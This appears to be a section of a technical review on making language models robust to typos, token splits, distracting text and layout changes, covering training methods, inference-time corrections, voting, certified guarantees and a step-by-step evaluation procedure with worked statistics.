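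Developers can make a model less sensitive to how text is split into tokens by splitting its training text at random. Steger, Li and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with about a billion parameters in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026). They fine-tuned it on 10,000 questions about the letters in words, each split in ten random ways, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on normal splits.

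An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly breaks a token into two smaller vocabulary entries, so it can't always reach every possible split. In the paper's example, StochasTok can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. The paper's own method, Uniform-K, picks with equal probability from all splits with a given number of extra tokens.

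| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, normal splits | Accuracy, random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal splits | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, 10% more tokens | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Uniform-K, 10% more tokens | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Uniform-K, twice as many tokens | 94.8% | 97.6% |

Training on random splits barely hurt performance on clean inputs. It makes the training text longer but adds no tokens when the model is in use. The last model did better on random splits than on normal ones, probably because shorter pieces reveal more of a word's letters.

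The benefit partly carried over to splits that a search program chose to cause errors. These splits cut the normally trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, while a model trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6%. But the main tests change the splits and not the letters, so they don't show that the training helps with typos. Questions about letters are also an extreme case. With random splits, an 8-billion-parameter Llama without this training lost only 6.8 points on easy science questions and 1.9 on everyday physics.

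Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how far changing the split can move the output of a one-layer model:

γ = √2 × ‖W‖ × (d ÷ (d − 1))² × C₁C₂ × √k

W contains the embeddings, d is the length of a hidden state, C₁C₂ reflects how strongly the attention layer can magnify a difference, and k is the number of changes to the split. Quadrupling k doubles the limit. The formula applies however the model was trained, so training on random splits lowers the limit only if it shrinks W or the constants, and the theorem doesn't show that it does. The researchers found that different splits of a word had more similar representations after this training, but they scaled the vectors to the same length before comparing them, so the comparison can't show whether W shrank.

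### Training on distractors

Yang and colleagues used their supermarket problems both to test models and to train Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each version on 30,000 problems with up to 15 reasoning steps. The table shows the share of solutions in which every step was correct.

| Distractors in training | Tested with distractors, up to 15 steps | With distractors, 16 to 22 steps | Without, up to 15 steps | Without, 16 to 22 steps |
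|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Few | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| Many | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| Mixture | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems of familiar length that contained distractors, without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training with only a few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points, which is hard to explain. Repeating each training run would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

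The gain on longer problems was much smaller. Even those problems used distractors from the same generator as in training, so the experiment can't show whether the model would ignore other kinds of irrelevant text.

Yang and colleagues then added a search that runs while the model solves a problem. The model generates several next steps, a second model scores them, and the search keeps only the best. This raised the accuracy of the model trained with many distractors from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer problems, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on the shorter ones. The search also uses several times as many tokens, because the model writes steps that are discarded.

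Lee and colleagues tried to teach models to ignore the misleading documents in NoisyBench. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give rewarded answers. One version rewarded only correct final answers. The other also asked the model to put the useful information, copied or paraphrased, between two tags, and gave a second reward if a judge model found that this information matched the reference. The table shows ordinary averages, calculated from the published scores, over the 11 datasets with hard negatives.

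| Method | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Special prompt | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reward for the answer and relevant information | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

The second reward added 2 to 3 points to the gain from the first. The paper reports much larger gains, including 306% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because its harmonic mean magnifies changes in very low scores. One published average also seems wrong. With random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B after training with both rewards, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores listed is about 45. The improvement over no remedy is therefore 25%, not 55%.

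The training and test questions came from different sources but contained the same three kinds of distractor. Lee and colleagues say the method also improves results on clean inputs.

### Distractions that change during training

A fixed set of distractors becomes less useful as the model learns to ignore them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, therefore made the model write new ones throughout its training. For each mathematics problem:

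1. The model solves the problem eight times.
2. The same model, with different instructions, writes two plausible but misleading hints.
3. The model solves the problem eight times with each hint.

Correct solutions earn a reward with or without a hint. The reward for a hint is the drop in the success rate:

reward = success rate without the hint − success rate with it

If the model succeeds 7 times out of 8 without a hint and 2 times out of 8 with one, the hint receives a reward of 0.625. If the model succeeds only once out of 8 without a hint, the reward cannot exceed 0.125. Training therefore favours hints that make the model fail at problems it could otherwise solve.

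Training with hints raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, tested without hints, from 47.8% to 58.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same budget reached 52.1% or 53.7%, depending on the algorithm, so the hints account for roughly half of the gain. Hints written in advance by Gemini 3 Flash helped less than hints that changed as the model did. The method requires 26 generated texts per training problem, compared with eight in ordinary training, but no extra computation when the trained model is used.

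The benefit carried over unevenly to other perturbations. The accuracy lost to distracting text fell from 9.4 to 4.9 on a version of MMLU and from 19.0 to 16.2 on OpenBookQA. On school arithmetic with irrelevant sentences, the loss didn't shrink (3.0 before and 3.1 after). These comparisons leave out the models that had the same budget without hints, so some of the improvement may come from additional practice at reasoning.

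### Subtracting the average shift

Typos and layout changes may shift a model's scores in a consistent direction. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) measures that shift and subtracts it.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero, and typos lower the score by 0.8 on average. A question that scores 0.5 when clean would then score −0.3 with typos, and the answer would change to "no". Adding 0.8 back corrects this, but adding it to a clean question that scores −0.5 would raise the score to 0.3 and turn a correct "no" into a wrong "yes". The researchers therefore fit a formula that predicts the shift from the model's hidden state, so the correction can vary between inputs. Fitting the formula requires clean and altered copies of some questions, but not the correct answers.

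The trials covered three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks. The table shows averages across tasks, with losses as a percentage of accuracy on unaltered inputs. "Text" here means typos, invisible characters and markup.

| Model and type of edit | Lost to edits | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layout | 17.9% | 93% | −2.9% |
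| Olmo-3-7B, layout | 16.7% | 68% | −3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layout | 26.2% | 20% | −4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, text | 2.8% | 55% | −1.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 26.9% | 51% | −12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 21.3% | 66% | −16.4% |

The correction is worthwhile only if enough inputs contain edits. For Llama with text edits, it recovers about 14% of clean accuracy on altered inputs (66% of the 21.3% lost) but loses 16.4% on clean ones, so it would help overall only if more than about half of the inputs were altered. For Qwen with layout edits, the threshold is about 15%.

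The researchers chose tasks on which edits had already lowered accuracy, so the losses are larger than on typical tasks. The layout corrections also worked on formats not used for fitting, but these were still changes of layout. Early trials on written answers were promising. Text edits lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K by 34 points, and a correction in an early layer recovered 63% to 69% of that loss, but a correction in layer 32 made the results worse.

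The method needs access to the model's internals but hardly any extra computation.

### Restating the question first

People who use a closed model can only change what they send it or how they use its replies. One option is *R³ Prompting* (2023), in which the model picks out the key sentences, rewrites the problem and then solves it, in three separate rounds. Solved examples in the prompt show the model which details to drop, such as the working hours of Josh's father in a problem about Josh's marbles.

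Song and Tavanapong reported in 2024 that irrelevant text lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy by more than 12% with each of four standard prompting methods. With their own method, NRP, the drop was about 1.9%.

In the GSM-Noise study of untidy arithmetic questions, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of getting a model to restate its input. Prompting improved performance by 2% to 12%, fine-tuning by 4% to 13%, and reinforcement learning by 3% to 25%.

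Restating a question takes roughly as many output tokens as the question itself contains, which is few for a school problem but many for a long document. It can also introduce errors. When Alexander and colleagues tested models with lookalike characters, the models replaced an unreadable detail with the familiar one from the textbook. A restatement with this error would still look clear, and the later steps would work from it instead of the original problem. Users could catch some of these mistakes if they were shown the restated question.

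### Longer reasoning and votes

The mathematical bound for chains of thought gives no reason to expect more steps to make a model more robust, so the case for longer reasoning depends on experiments. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested written reasoning on Claude Opus 4.5, using inputs with typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Reasoning made the model more accurate, correcting 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but it only reduced the loss from the edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

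They also concluded that solved examples in the prompt raise accuracy but often increase brittleness. Their March results don't consistently show greater brittleness, since adding examples reduced the average loss for four of the six open-weight models (from 2.8 to 1.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B) and increased it for the other two.

Another option is to collect several answers and take the most common one. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. If it's right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so a vote can also make a model more consistently wrong.

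Running the same prompt five times and taking the most common answer evens out random variation, but it can't remove an error that the wording causes every time. Voting across five different phrasings can, as long as they don't all cause the same error. Both methods use about five times as many tokens as a single answer.

Voting over repeated answers doesn't help much when the same bad influence affects every attempt. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) put irrelevant or wrong steps in the solved examples in the prompt. Voting and asking the model to correct itself both had limited success. Their own method first rewrites the faulty examples, using one clean example as a guide, and then takes a vote.

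### What a guarantee would mean

A certified guarantee is a proof that no edit within a set limit, such as replacing up to two words, changes the model's answer. Testing can't provide this assurance because it can only cover some of the possible edits.

A common way to get such a guarantee is to run the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and take a vote. Suppose a program must decide whether a 100-word message is a complaint. It makes many copies, each showing only 10 words chosen at random, and the model classifies 80% of the copies as complaints. Replacing one word affects only the 10% of copies that show it. Replacing any two words can therefore change at most 20% of the votes, which leaves at least 60% for "complaint".

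The guarantee requires many runs of the model, and accuracy falls because the model receives only a tenth of each message. It also ensures that the answer stays the same even if the answer is wrong. Replacing "now" with "not" in "I am now satisfied" changes one word but reverses the meaning, so the answer should change. A useful guarantee would have to exclude such edits, and counting the changed words can't identify them.

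Zhou and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer runs. For a certified question, no more than 10% of random edits of a given type should lead to a wrong answer, so an individual edit can still cause an error. With layout edits, their correction raised the share of questions they could certify from 9.4% to 55.7% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 7.9% to 17.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Guarantees are harder to give for open-ended answers because two good summaries of an article rarely match word for word. A guarantee would need a precise rule for when two texts mean the same thing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that overall similarity isn't enough, because a summary can stay almost the same while one number or medical condition changes.

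Li and colleagues' training method splits two summaries at punctuation marks, matches the parts with similar meanings, and penalises the largest differences most. After training on news, a small model's summaries of biomedical articles changed less in meaning when the articles were edited (0.19, compared with 0.33 for an older method that compares whole outputs). On news, the new method was slightly worse (0.20, compared with 0.18). Li and colleagues don't claim that it gives a guarantee.

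### How to check a model before use

Even without a guarantee, an organisation can measure how well a model handles the kind of input the organisation receives. For example, a shop might want a model to answer questions about its returns policy and have 400 past questions with known answers.

1. **Choose realistic edits.** The shop's own messages show which typos, pasted symbols, stray remarks and phrasings customers produce. Questions with missing or contradictory details belong in a separate test. If the shop is testing a remedy, it should keep at least one type of edit out of the tuning.

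2. **Check the meaning.** Two people who haven't seen the model's answers decide whether each altered question still has the same correct answer. The shop drops the ones that don't and records how many there were.

3. **Run every version several times.** This includes the clean version, with the same settings that customers will get. Suppose the model gets 360 questions right on one clean run. On a second, 10 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong ones become right, so about 20 changes occur without any edit. The shop should also record the number of tokens and count unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.

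4. **Compare each question with its own altered version.** With typos, suppose 28 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong ones become right. The net loss is 18 out of 400, or 4.5 points. If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of questions, the standard error is:

   √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(38 − 0.81) ÷ 400 = 1.5 points

The loss from typos is probably between 1.5 and 7.5 points (95% interval). Treating the two scores as separate samples would widen the interval to about 0 to 9, leaving it unclear whether typos do any harm.

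5. **Report the worst case beside the average.** Six types of edit might cost 2 points on average while the worst costs 6. Because the worst of six results is partly bad luck, the shop should identify the worst edit on half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half. It should also report how many questions the model gets right under all six edits. If that is 70%, and the model gets 82% right on all of six clean runs, the edits account for about 12 points of the difference from a perfect score, and the other 18 would be there anyway.
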